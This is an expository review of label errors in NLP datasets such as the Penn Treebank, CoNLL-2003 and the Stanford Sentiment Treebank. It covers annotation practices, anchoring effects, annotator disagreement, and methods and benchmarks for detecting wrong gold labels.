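# Label errors in the Penn Treebank, CoNLL-2003 and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and their effect on model evaluation

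## How labelled test sets are made and what counts as a label error

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news stories in which annotators marked every name as a person, location, organisation or miscellaneous. Since 2003 researchers have used its English part to score programs that find names in text. One story mentions heroin being smuggled "from Turkey to Antwerp". The annotators labelled Turkey LOC, for location, but labelled Antwerp ORG, for organisation, though the word plainly refers to the city. *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives this passage as an example of a mistake in the dataset. A program that correctly labels Antwerp LOC loses marks because its answer doesn't match the dataset's label.

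Much language-processing research relies on labelled datasets. People label a body of text, a program learns from one part of it, and researchers score the program on another part by comparing its answers with the labels. A label in the dataset is called a *gold label*, and it is treated as the right answer even if it is wrong. A *label error* is a gold label that is wrong under the dataset's own annotation guidelines, the instructions that the annotators were given. The *label error rate* is the share of gold labels that are wrong, and it depends on whether words or sentences are counted. For example, if one word in a hundred has a wrong label and the errors are scattered, about one sentence in five contains an error.

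### Scoring against gold labels

A program learns from a dataset's training set. Researchers hold back the test set for scoring, so that a program cannot do well by memorising. Many datasets also have a development set for tuning. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder report that the English data has 946 articles for training, 216 for development and 231 for testing. Errors in the training set may teach a program something false, while errors in the test set distort the measurement of its performance.

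When every item has exactly one label, models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. A model that matches 970 of 1,000 gold labels has an accuracy of 97%. The other 30 items are *measured errors*, where the answer differs from the gold label, whichever is wrong.

Accuracy works badly for names. Most words in a news story belong to no name, so a program that found nothing at all would still match most of the gold labels. CoNLL-2003 therefore uses F1, which counts whole *mentions*, a mention being a span of text that names something. Precision is the share of the program's mentions that are correct. Recall is the share of the gold mentions that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

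F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A predicted mention counts as correct only if its boundaries and type exactly match those of a gold mention. For example, if a text has ten gold mentions and a program outputs eight, six of which match, precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. Suppose one of the two wrong outputs labelled Antwerp as LOC, and the gold label was ORG by mistake. Correcting the gold label to LOC brings the matches to seven and raises precision to 0.875, recall to 0.70, and F1 to 0.78. The wrong gold label had counted as two errors, a spurious LOC and a missing ORG. In the full test set of 5,648 mentions, the same correction would add only about 0.02 of a percentage point to F1, so label errors have a noticeable effect there only when there are many of them.

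### The three datasets

*Building a large annotated corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words of American English. Every token (a word or punctuation mark) has a part-of-speech tag, which gives its grammatical category. There are 36 such tags, and 12 more for punctuation and currency symbols. For example, *hit* is tagged VBD (past-tense verb) in "the company hit a snag" and VBN (past participle) in "a company hard hit by losses".

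The English part of CoNLL-2003 has 35,089 labelled mentions across its training, development and test sets. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder illustrate the task with a sentence about a U.N. official named Ekeus who heads for Baghdad, in which *U.N.* is labelled ORG (organization), *Ekeus* PER (person) and *Baghdad* LOC (location). The fourth label, MISC, is for names that fit none of these types, including adjectives such as *Italian* and events such as the *1000 Lakes Rally*.

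*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 film-review sentences. For example, "very funny" might be labelled positive and the longer phrase "not very funny" negative. Researchers mostly test on whole sentences, with either five classes from very negative to very positive (SST-5) or two classes and no neutral sentences (SST-2).

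### By hand, by correction, by vote

Annotators at the University of Antwerp labelled the names in CoNLL-2003 by hand, mostly following the conventions of the Message Understanding Conferences, an earlier series of competitions. Annotators who label from scratch judge the text directly, without suggested labels. But the work is slow and repetitive, and they can easily lose attention and skip a word, press the wrong key or forget part of the guidelines.

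Correcting a machine's output is much faster than tagging by hand. Babarczy, Carroll and Sampson, in *Definitional, personal, and mechanical constraints on part of speech annotation performance*, timed two experts on samples of 3,000 words. Tagging by hand took them 315 and 325 minutes, and correcting an automatic tagger's output took 90 and 109. The makers of the Penn Treebank also worked by correction, after their own experiment favoured it. Correction risks *anchoring*, the tendency of people who see a proposed answer to give one close to it.

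Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured the effect in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from essays by learners of English. Their annotators were five students with two months of training and five more months of annotation experience. For each sentence, one student tagged the words from scratch and a second reviewed those tags. A third reviewed the output of a program called the Turbo tagger, and a fourth reviewed the output of the Stanford tagger. None of the reviewers knew where the tags came from. This produced three sets of gold labels for the same text, and Berzak and colleagues scored both taggers on each set.

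| Origin of the gold labels | Turbo tagger, accuracy | Stanford tagger, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human tags, then human review | 95.32% | 95.59% |
| Turbo output, then human review | 97.62% | 96.64% |
| Stanford output, then human review | 96.43% | 97.76% |

The two programs scored about the same on the human-made labels. On labels that started as its own output, each program scored about a point higher than the other and had about half as many measured errors as on the human-made labels. Each also scored higher on labels that started as the other's output than on the human-made ones, presumably because the two programs produce many of the same labels.

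The fifth student then acted as judge and ranked the competing tags without knowing their origin. The judges preferred the human-made tag in 64% of 199 disputes with the Turbo-based labels and in 57% of 201 disputes with the Stanford-based labels, though the second margin was too small to be statistically significant. When a reviewer had accepted a tag that only the Turbo tagger had proposed, the judges preferred the human-made tag 85% of the time. When both programs had proposed the tag, the judges were evenly divided, preferring the human-made one in 52% of 243 cases. Anchoring therefore seems to have let some plain errors through and, in other cases, to have settled close calls in the machine's favour, which raises the machine's score even if the resulting label is defensible.

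Babarczy and colleagues had earlier concluded that experts resist a tagger's errors well. In their test, one expert corrected the tagger's output while the other picked tags from a dictionary menu. If the correcting expert were deferring to the tagger, the two should have agreed less than when both used the menu. Agreement did fall, from 98.0% to 96.3% on one text and 95.4% on another, but it rose to 98.1% and 97.3% once they excluded cases in which the tagger's dictionary allowed a tag that the scheme forbids (*disturbing* as an adjective, for example). However, those cases make up 134 of the 300 disagreements, and in them an expert had apparently left a forbidden tag in place, which one could as easily call anchoring. The study also had only two annotators and measured their agreement with each other, whereas Berzak and colleagues compared the labels directly with the machine's output,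 so the later result deserves more weight.

Work on other tasks suggests that the size of the effect depends on the circumstances. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reports that suggestions moved experts' labels closer to the model's, and that in one of two fields this bias remained after the suggestions stopped. Annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) accepted about 70% of suggestions throughout. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who had to type in a correction for every machine error they flagged corrected fewer errors, so effort is part of the explanation, along with deference.

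The third method is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Crowdworkers supplied the judgements behind the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Voting corrects most independent mistakes. If five workers each have a 10% chance of independently choosing the wrong one of two labels, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting doesn't help when a sentence misleads most readers in the same way, and it discards the minority's answer even when that answer is reasonable.

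Anchoring can affect votes too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers mark themes in transcripts of community conversations, and kept a label if at least three of five workers chose it. Some workers saw suggestions from a language model. They were no faster than the others, but they adopted the suggestions often enough to shift the distribution of labels. The model's measured performance rose significantly when those labels were used as the gold standard.

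### Slips, gaps and double readings

People use "label error" for at least three things: a mistake that clearly violates the guidelines, a case that the guidelines leave open and annotators labelled differently, and a text that can be read in two ways.

A slip is an error where one label is correct and the dataset has a different one. Labelling Antwerp as an organisation is a slip. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) reports another in CoNLL-2003, where *Durban*, the South African city, is labelled as a person.

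Blaheta's *Handling noisy training and testing data* (2002) sorts errors in the Penn Treebank by how they can be repaired. In Type A errors, the annotator's intention is clear and a program can make the correction. For example, under the guidelines, annotators tag the logical subject of a passive verb on the noun phrase, such as "the dealers" in "started by the dealers". Some annotators tag the whole phrase beginning with "by" instead, and a simple rule can move the tag. Type B errors need a person to correct them, though the right label is obvious once someone looks. Blaheta divides them into two kinds. B1 errors follow a pattern that helps people find them, such as tagging words like *hit* as VBD instead of VBN. B2 errors are isolated accidents, such as tagging the verb *long* as an adjective. To find a B2 error, someone generally has to read through a program's supposed mistakes and notice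 that the gold label is wrong.

Blaheta's Type C covers cases where the guidelines omit a construction or describe it unclearly, so annotators fell back on intuition. English has one postposition, *ago*, and the treebank has no tag for postpositions. In six sections of the corpus annotators sometimes tagged *ago* as a preposition, and in the others they always tagged it as an adverb. Neither tag breaks a rule, but the corpus is inconsistent, and a model that has learned one tag is marked wrong wherever the test set uses the other. The treebank lacks an annotation convention for *ago*, meaning a rule that settles a case where more than one label is defensible. Klie and colleagues found a similar inconsistency within a single tennis report in CoNLL-2003, where *Wimbledon* in "Wimbledon champion" is labelled as a location in the body of the article and as MISC in the headline.

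A double reading occurs when the text itself is ambiguous. Klie and colleagues give the example "They were visiting relatives", in which *visiting* can be a verb or an adjective. An annotator who sees only this sentence has no basis for choosing. Klie and colleagues do not call either label incorrect, but like many authors they count inconsistent labels as errors along with incorrect ones, which produces a higher count than counting only slips.

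Blaheta examined every measured error in the output of a program that assigns the treebank's function tags (subject, time phrase and so on), for one section of the corpus. The program was at fault in 44% of cases, and faulty grammatical analysis in its input accounted for another 20%. The treebank was definitely wrong in 18%, Type C inconsistencies made up 13%, and 6% were doubtful, so definite treebank errors and open cases were about equally common. Blaheta co-wrote the program and so was not the most neutral judge. The method also cannot reveal errors that the program and the treebank share, as Blaheta points out.

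The precision of part-of-speech tagging is limited by the vagueness of the tagging scheme and by how accurately people can apply it. Babarczy and colleagues compare this to measuring a cloud, which has no definite size beyond some degree of precision because its edge is fuzzy, though the instruments may reach their limit long before that point. Babarczy and Sampson independently tagged about 6,000 words of informal English. They agreed on 97.4% of the tags and traced each of the 183 disagreements to a cause.

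| Cause of disagreement | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | 21 | 11.5% | A word skipped by accident |
| Misjudgement or slip | 53 | 29.0% | *to* in "to Norman" as an infinitive marker |
| Participles | 29 | 15.8% | *training* as noun or participle |
| Gap in the lists of the scheme | 6 | 3.3% | *better off* as an idiom or as two words |
| Missing information | 59 | 32.2% | *Medau* in "Medau Society" as surname or organisation |
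| Vague or inconsistent scheme | 15 | 8.2% | *A.G.M.* as code name or common noun |

In the largest group of disagreements, there was a definite answer, but an annotator could not easily know it. For example, the scheme tags a name according to its original bearer, so *Medau* counts as a surname because it was originally the name of the man who devised the society's exercises. Only 15 disagreements came from the scheme itself, about 2.5 for every thousand words, and ten of those concerned acronyms, which one new rule might settle. This evidence suggests that annotators' ability to apply a scheme limits accuracy well before indeterminacy in the language does. The conditions were unusual, though. The scheme has 333 tags and puts precise definition above almost everything else, and Sampson, one of the two annotators, wrote it. Blaheta's more even split between errors and open cases may be closer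 to what looser guidelines produce, although it comes from a different task.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes three problems that call for different responses. If an annotator fails to follow the instructions, the annotator needs retraining or feedback. If the instructions do not determine an answer, someone has to rewrite them. Better instructions do not help when the text itself does not contain enough information for any answer.

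### When disagreement is information

Some researchers reject the idea of a single gold label for texts with two readings. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term *human label variation* for plausible differences between annotators, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty or honest difference of opinion. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. The argument is that careful people often give different answers to the same question about a text, and if these differences were only noise, they should fade as more answers are collected. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted as ratings accumulated in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A single gold label therefore discards real information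 about the text and marks a model wrong for an answer that many people would give. Plank wants dataset makers to publish every annotator's labels, and evaluators to compare a model's output with the whole distribution of human answers.

The case is strongest for tasks like sentiment or offensiveness. Plank grants that a single truth makes sense where people mostly agree, such as on whether *learn* is a verb. She also accepts that some differences are just errors, from lapses of attention for instance, and calls for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case.

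In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a procedure to separate label errors from legitimate disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They could give a pair more than one label, and had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

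In one example pair, the first sentence is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and all four annotators later approved. One chose entailment, but all four, including the one who chose it, later rejected it. The fourth chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation, though two others accepted it. Under the rule, contradiction is therefore also an error.

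In 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%), at least one annotator no longer stood by an explanation of their own. A label counted as an error only if its annotators no longer stood by any explanation for it. This made 129 of the 878 labels errors, or about 15%, with each label counted once per pair. An average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so the data contained both mistakes and legitimate variation, and the annotators could tell many of them apart by looking again. The percentages do not apply to other datasets, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their pairs from a pool in which earlier annotators had already disagreed. Self-rejection is also an imperfect test, because annotators can make the same mistake twice, or may reject their own explanation because a colleague's persuaded them. In 51.6% of the pairs, at least one explanation failed to convince a majority of the other annotators, and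 a rule based on colleagues' judgements would have counted 236 labels as errors instead of 129.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and showed that the effect of ambiguity depends on how an error is defined. When every departure from the consensus label counted as an error, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error, though this is partly built in because the study identified ambiguity from the pattern of annotations. When only labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes counted, ambiguous pairs had about two-thirds the odds of other pairs, and nearly all the variation was between annotators rather than between texts.

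Other papers go further in separating annotation errors from legitimate variation. *EVADE* (2025) has language models write and check the explanations. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) classifies 300 crowd annotations of how neighbouring passages relate, and attributes 31% to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error. In that task, a label that differs from the others is more often a second reading than a mistake. In part-of-speech tagging under a detailed scheme, mistakes seem more common than second readings, judging by the 15 cases out of 183 that the experts found vague.

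### Why agreement does not show correctness

Makers of datasets often report agreement between annotators as evidence of quality, but it only sets a lower limit on the error rate. If every token has exactly one right tag, at least one annotator is wrong wherever two disagree, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. The 2.6% disagreement between Babarczy and Sampson would therefore mean an average error rate of at least 1.3% each. The true rate could be higher, because annotators who make the same mistake agree. Chew and colleagues give an example in which two annotators both misjudge an ambiguous claim. The same would happen if both misunderstood the guidelines in the same way or accepted the same wrong tag from a machine. In the 2019 study of expert annotators, agreement rose when they were shown suggestions, while their labels moved towards the model's.

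Low agreement between annotators does not necessarily mean the labels are bad. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and rose only to 0.50 after they removed every label and explanation that its own annotator had rejected.

How many people in a larger crowd chose a label is also a weak guide to whether it is an error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took label counts for the same 500 pairs from an earlier study, in which 100 crowdworkers labelled each pair, and ranked the labels from least to most often chosen. Of the 100 least chosen labels, 35 were errors by their definition, compared with about 15 in a random 100. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator had reread the explanation and stood by it.

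## Methods for finding label errors

Rechecking every label is the most thorough way to find errors, but the Penn Treebank alone has millions of words, so researchers usually have a program flag suspicious labels and then check only those by hand. They judge these programs by precision and recall, which are also used to score name recognition. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the program flags. Low precision means people spend time checking correct labels, while errors the program misses stay in the dataset.

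### Identical text with different labels

If a passage appears twice in a corpus and one of its words has a different tag each time, one of the tags is probably a mistake. Dickinson and Meurers built a method on this idea, which they called variation n-grams, in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation* (2003). An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The method needs only the tagged corpus, not a trained model.

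The program first lists every word that occurs with more than one tag. Most of these words are not errors, since many English words have more than one grammatical role. The program then adds a neighbouring word on one side and keeps the longer stretch only if it occurs at least twice and the tag still varies. It repeats this, one word at a time, until no stretch can be extended further. The output is a list of words whose tags differ even though the words around them are the same.

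The phrase "ward off a hostile takeover attempt" appears more than once in the Wall Street Journal articles of the Penn Treebank. *Off* is tagged as a preposition in one place and as a particle, a word that belongs to the verb, in another. *Off* can be either, but not in the same phrase with the same meaning, so at least one tag is wrong.

When two occurrences of the same stretch of text are tagged differently, a difference at the edge of the stretch is weaker evidence of an error. For example, a corpus might contain both "the company hit a snag" and "the company hit hardest by losses". The shared stretch ends at *hit*, and whether *hit* is a past-tense verb or a past participle depends on the next word, so the two tags should differ. Dickinson and Meurers therefore distrusted words at the edge and relied on those with shared text on both sides. Dickinson's *Error Detection and Correction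 in Annotated Corpora* (2005) reports a 224-word stretch that occurs twice in the Wall Street Journal corpus, with ten differences in tagging.

Dickinson and Meurers checked 2,495 flagged words in that corpus and found that 2,436 (98%) were errors. Fixing these took 4,417 tag corrections, because a flagged word can have a wrong tag in several copies of the same stretch of text. This precision is much higher than that of any other method described here.

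The program's weakness is recall, because it cannot flag a word in a sentence that resembles no other, or a word with the same wrong tag in every copy. It also does not show which of the competing tags is right. Dickinson trained taggers to choose, and they corrected errors with 85% accuracy, so a person still has to check. The thesis also extends the method to sentence structure by looking for words such as "last month" that form a phrase in one place and not in another. When Klie and colleagues tried the method on CoNLL-2003, it found only 3% of the mistakes that most other methods caught easily, because few names recur in exactly the same surroundings. Wording repeats even less in film reviews, which make up the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

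### Predicting labels that the model has not seen

A trained model can help check the labels of a sentence that occurs only once, because it generalises from similar sentences. In *held-out prediction*, a program divides the dataset into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine and has it label the tenth. The program flags every gold label that differs from the model's prediction, then repeats the process until each part has been held out. This rotation is known as cross-validation.

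The model must not train on the labels it is checking, or it will tend to reproduce them, including the mistakes. When Klie and colleagues trained models on the labels being checked, recall of label errors fell by 30 percentage points on CoNLL-2003 and by 64 on IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

Names that occur in many sentences pose a further problem. In "Chicago won game 1", *Chicago* is a basketball team and should have the label ORG. If annotators labelled it LOC in several such sentences, a model that trains on some of them will probably repeat the mistake on the others, and the program will flag nothing. *CrossWeigh* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2019) uses an *entity-disjoint filter* to try to prevent this. For each held-out part, the filter removes from the training data every sentence that contains any name found in that part. The model then has to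 label *Chicago* from the surrounding words and from what it has learned about other names. The filter leaves a smaller training set, of about 9,000 sentences when there are ten parts.

Wang and colleagues ran the procedure three times with different random divisions, so a sentence could be flagged up to three times. One sentence flagged all three times was the football result "Hapoel Haifa 3 Maccabi Tel Aviv 1", in which the annotators had labelled *Tel Aviv* rather than *Maccabi Tel Aviv* as an organisation. When Wang and colleagues checked 100 random flagged sentences, 27 contained a label error. They also tried the method on the test set, where they had already corrected errors in 186 sentences by hand. It flagged an average of 573 test sentences, of which 144 were among the 186, for a precision of 25% and a recall of 77%. Flagging sentences at random would have given a precision of about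 5%.

It is unclear whether the filter's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. CrossWeigh was designed to train better models by giving flagged sentences less weight, and the filter helped with this. One model's F1 rose from 92.87 to 93.19 with the full method, but only to 92.88 without the filter. However, *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (Wang and Mueller, 2022) found no benefit from the filter when the goal was to find errors, and noted that it often removes many names from the training data. Rücker and Akbik (2023) reused the CrossWeigh approach in three rounds of checking to make CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003.

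Held-out prediction misses errors that the annotators made consistently. In American sports listings such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE", the gold labels mark the visiting team as an organisation and the home team as a location. Wang and colleagues found only one exception in more than 100 cases, and left these labels alone because they were consistent and broadly followed the guidelines. A model will learn such a pattern whether it is a sensible convention or a mistake, so its predictions will match the labels and the program will not flag them.

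### Weak models that agree with one another

Reiss and colleagues found their method by accident. While looking for names that the programs of 2003 had missed and modern ones could find, they noticed that about a third of the examples they examined were errors in the gold labels. They then searched for such errors by comparing the answers of groups of models, called *ensembles*.

Reiss and colleagues' first ensemble was the saved output of the 16 programs that entered the original CoNLL-2003 competition. That output does not cover the training set, so they built a second ensemble of 17 models using BERT, a pre-trained language model that represents each word as a list of 768 numbers. For 16 of the models, they compressed the list in different random ways to between 32 and 256 numbers, then trained a simple classifier on the result. The seventeenth used the full list. The third ensemble used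 the same 17 designs with ten-part cross-validation over the whole corpus. This required 170 classifiers, which took a few hours to train on an old laptop.

Each ensemble produced one list of gold mentions that its models did not find and another of mentions that they found but that were not in the gold labels. Reviewers started with the cases where all the models agreed, moved on to those with less agreement, and stopped when fewer than 20% of the flagged labels were wrong. A second person audited every decision. The ensembles flagged 3,182 of the corpus's 35,089 labelled mentions, and the reviewers judged 850 of these (27%) to be wrong. They noticed another 470 errors near the flagged mentions.

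Reiss and colleagues deliberately used weak models. The competition entries had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.89, and the researchers tuned their own models to roughly that range. F1 measures how well a model's answers match the gold labels, errors included, so a model with a perfect score would flag nothing. A single weak model is unreliable, but different weak models are unlikely to make the same mistake, so when they all give the same answer and the gold label differs, that is evidence that the label is wrong.

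In this study, more accurate models found fewer errors because they flagged fewer labels for reviewers to check. The models in the cross-validation ensemble reached F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.94, because the random split let them train on articles from December 1996, the month of the test articles, whereas the official training articles are all from August. On the training set, where the models' answers matched the gold labels most closely, the ensembles flagged only 4.5% of mentions, compared with 22.6% on the test set. Of the labels flagged on the training set, 34% were wrong, compared with 23% elsewhere.

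Klie and colleagues found that more accurate models usually detected errors better, especially in part-of-speech tags, though for names and similar spans there was mostly no clear relationship. They did confirm one part of the argument for weak models, which is that in plain held-out prediction, the model with the lowest recall on the task often found the largest share of the errors. But that model also flagged far more correct labels. CrossWeigh shows the same trade-off. With a weaker model, it flagged 822 test sentences instead of 573 and found about two more errors.

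Using varied models may matter more than using weak ones. Of the confirmed errors in the development and test sets that either the competition entries or the 17 BERT-based models flagged, only about a quarter were flagged by both. One reason is that the BERT-based models, unlike the competition entries, could output names that crossed sentence boundaries, so they exposed places where the corpus had split a sentence in the middle of a name.

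Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Wang and Mueller compared the Reiss corrections with the test set that Wang and colleagues had corrected, and estimated that about 8% of the Reiss corrections were wrong. Some of these are disputes about convention. In a football headline about Japan and China, Reiss and colleagues changed both names to ORG, whereas Wang and colleagues read the guidelines as requiring LOC for countries, even when the name stands for a team.

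### Confident learning

The methods so far use only the label a model ranks highest. Most models also give each possible label a probability, and a difference from the gold label is stronger evidence of an error when the model gives its own label a probability of 95% than when it gives 55%. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses the gold labels and the probabilities from held-out prediction to estimate how many labels of each type are wrong.

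The method first sets a threshold for each label. For label *j*, it takes all the items with gold label *j* and averages the probability that the model gave to *j*:

t(*j*) = average of p(*j*) over the items with gold label *j*

The method then takes *j* as an item's true label if the model's probability for *j* is at least t(*j*). If more than one label meets its threshold, the method takes the one with the highest probability. If none does, it leaves the item out of the count.

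Suppose there are eight film reviews, four with each gold label:

| Review | Gold label | p(positive) | p(negative) | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.95 | 0.05 | positive |
| 2 | positive | 0.90 | 0.10 | positive |
| 3 | positive | 0.85 | 0.15 | positive |
| 4 | positive | 0.10 | 0.90 | negative |
| 5 | negative | 0.20 | 0.80 | negative |
| 6 | negative | 0.25 | 0.75 | negative |
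| 7 | negative | 0.35 | 0.65 | negative |
| 8 | negative | 0.64 | 0.36 | neither |

The threshold for positive is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70. For negative it is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.36) / 4 = 0.64. The counts go into a matrix with a row for each gold label and a column for each apparent true label:

| | Apparently positive | Apparently negative |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label positive | 3 | 1 |
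| Gold label negative | 0 | 3 |

Entries off the diagonal are suspected errors, so the method flags review 4. Plain held-out prediction would also flag review 8, because the model gives it a higher probability of being positive than negative. Confident learning does not flag it, because 0.64 is low compared with the probabilities this model usually assigns to positive reviews. This guards against false alarms from a model that is overconfident in one label.

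The method estimates the error rate by scaling each row to the true number of items with that gold label. The second row becomes 0 and 4, and the estimate is one wrong label in eight.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat off. A key condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the item's true class. This is somewhat plausible, since, as they note, people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. But errors in text often depend on the particular words. *Working with Label Errors in NLP*, by Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), describes two annotators who confused the noun *advice* with the verb *advise* because the spellings are similar, a risk few other nouns share. The proof does not cover such cases, so the method's value for text has to be judged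 by testing it.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to flag labels in popular test sets for people to review. For *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), Chong, Hong and Manning had crowdworkers recheck the 1,310 flagged IMDb reviews. At least three of five workers upheld the original label in 769 cases (59%), compared with 585 in the earlier check. Both checks covered the same reviews, so the difference came from the checking. When Chong and colleagues tried the earlier procedure, some workers spent implausibly little time on the text, so the researchers added safeguards, and agreement between workers rose.

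Wang and Mueller adapted this approach to data with a label on every token. They ranked sentences rather than individual tokens, because a reviewer has to read the whole sentence to judge a token's label. They compared 11 ways of turning token scores into a sentence score, treating the 186 sentences that Wang and colleagues had corrected as the known errors. The best method, which was also one of the simplest, uses the lowest probability that the model assigns to any gold label in the sentence. If the gold labels in a four-token sentence have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04, the sentence scores 0.04, which puts it near the top of the list for review. The average is 0.75, and in a longer sentence the one bad label would barely affect the average.

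They measured each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences with errors come first and about 0.05 here if the order is random. With a BERT model, the worst-token score, a simple probability, reached 0.44. Counting the tokens where the model's label differed from the gold label gave 0.34, and counting the tokens flagged by confident learning, which uses thresholds, gave 0.31. When they took as many sentences from the top of the worst-token list as there were sentences with errors, about half of them contained an error.

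### Pre-trained and large language models

Chong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took a language model already trained on large amounts of text, trained it further on the task, and sorted the held-out items by *loss*, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the gold label. The loss is about 0.7 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. People then check the items with the highest loss.

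On IMDb, 69% of the reviews flagged by a group of three such models were errors, compared with 41% of an equal number flagged by confident learning. On Amazon product reviews, the figures were 66% and 51%. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of five workers upheld it. This comparison of methods is not quite fair, because the confident learning results came from an older and weaker model. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the probabilities from their own models, the ranking hardly changed, so the gain came from the better model. Among 13 language models they tried on part-of-speech tags in tweets, those with lower loss on the task were consistently better at finding errors, contrary to what one might expect from the Reiss ensembles.

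Results depend heavily on the type of error. The tweets had tags from both experts and crowdworkers, so Chong and colleagues could insert real human mistakes into the expert tags. In one version, they replaced expert tags with those of individual workers who had disagreed, until 5% of the tags were wrong. In another, they used the crowd's majority tag throughout, which made about 20% of the tags wrong, often consistently.

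| Inserted errors in the tweets | Random order (approximate) | Confident learning, older model | Three pre-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual workers' tags, 5% wrong | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Crowd's majority tags, 20% wrong | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

*Average precision of each ranking, from Chong and colleagues.*

The pre-trained models were more than ten times as good as chance at finding scattered individual errors. They were only a little more than twice as good as chance at finding errors that crowd workers shared, and only slightly better than the older model. They had learned these shared errors from their training data.

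Chong and colleagues also warn against using the method to clean a test set that will be used to compare different kinds of models. The cleaning may favour models similar to the one used to select labels for checking, because it corrects the errors that lower those models' scores and leaves others in place. Taggers gained a similar advantage in the anchoring experiments when the gold labels started as their own output.

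Newer work uses large language models to judge labels from written instructions. Because these models are not trained on the dataset, they do not pick up the annotators' habits, but they may not follow the annotators' conventions. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) combines language-model judges with manual relabelling for two tasks, detecting a writer's stance and detecting sentiment towards a topic. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) tested several models on automatically assigned name labels in Luxembourgish and compared their judgments with a consensus of human annotators. Proprietary models did best, with large open ones close behind. One model agreed with the humans less often than chance would predict, apparently because it rated sentences without any names as badly labelled. Many sentences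 in a news corpus contain no names, so such a model would produce many false alarms there, making the real errors hard to find.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) concerns two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Manual checking of 275 items from one dataset and 100 from the other found errors in about 42% of them. The paper describes a system in which a language model directs people to the items most likely to be wrong, and reports that this greatly reduced the work without lowering the quality of the corrections. However, with so many errors, even an item picked at random would be wrong about two times in five. Picking out errors is much harder when only a few labels in a hundred are wrong.

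### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

The inventors of most of these methods tested them on data they chose themselves. Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 of the methods and ran them on nine English datasets, of which three have labels on whole texts, two have part-of-speech tags, and four have labels on spans such as names. In six of the datasets, the errors came from earlier manual corrections or from disagreement between annotators. Three of those six are small sets of crowdworkers' labels that experts later corrected. In the other three, including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, Klie and colleagues created the errors by changing about 5% of the labels at random.

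The table gives results for the methods that flag labels outright. Each figure is an F1 score for finding errors.

| Method | Sentiment Treebank, random errors | GUM part-of-speech tags, random errors | IMDb, real errors | CoNLL-2003, real errors | Harmonic mean, all datasets tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Repeated predictions of one model, combined | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
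| Vote of different types of model | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Confident learning | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Ensemble in the style of Reiss and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Variation n-grams | – | 0.55 | – | 0.02 | 0.08 |

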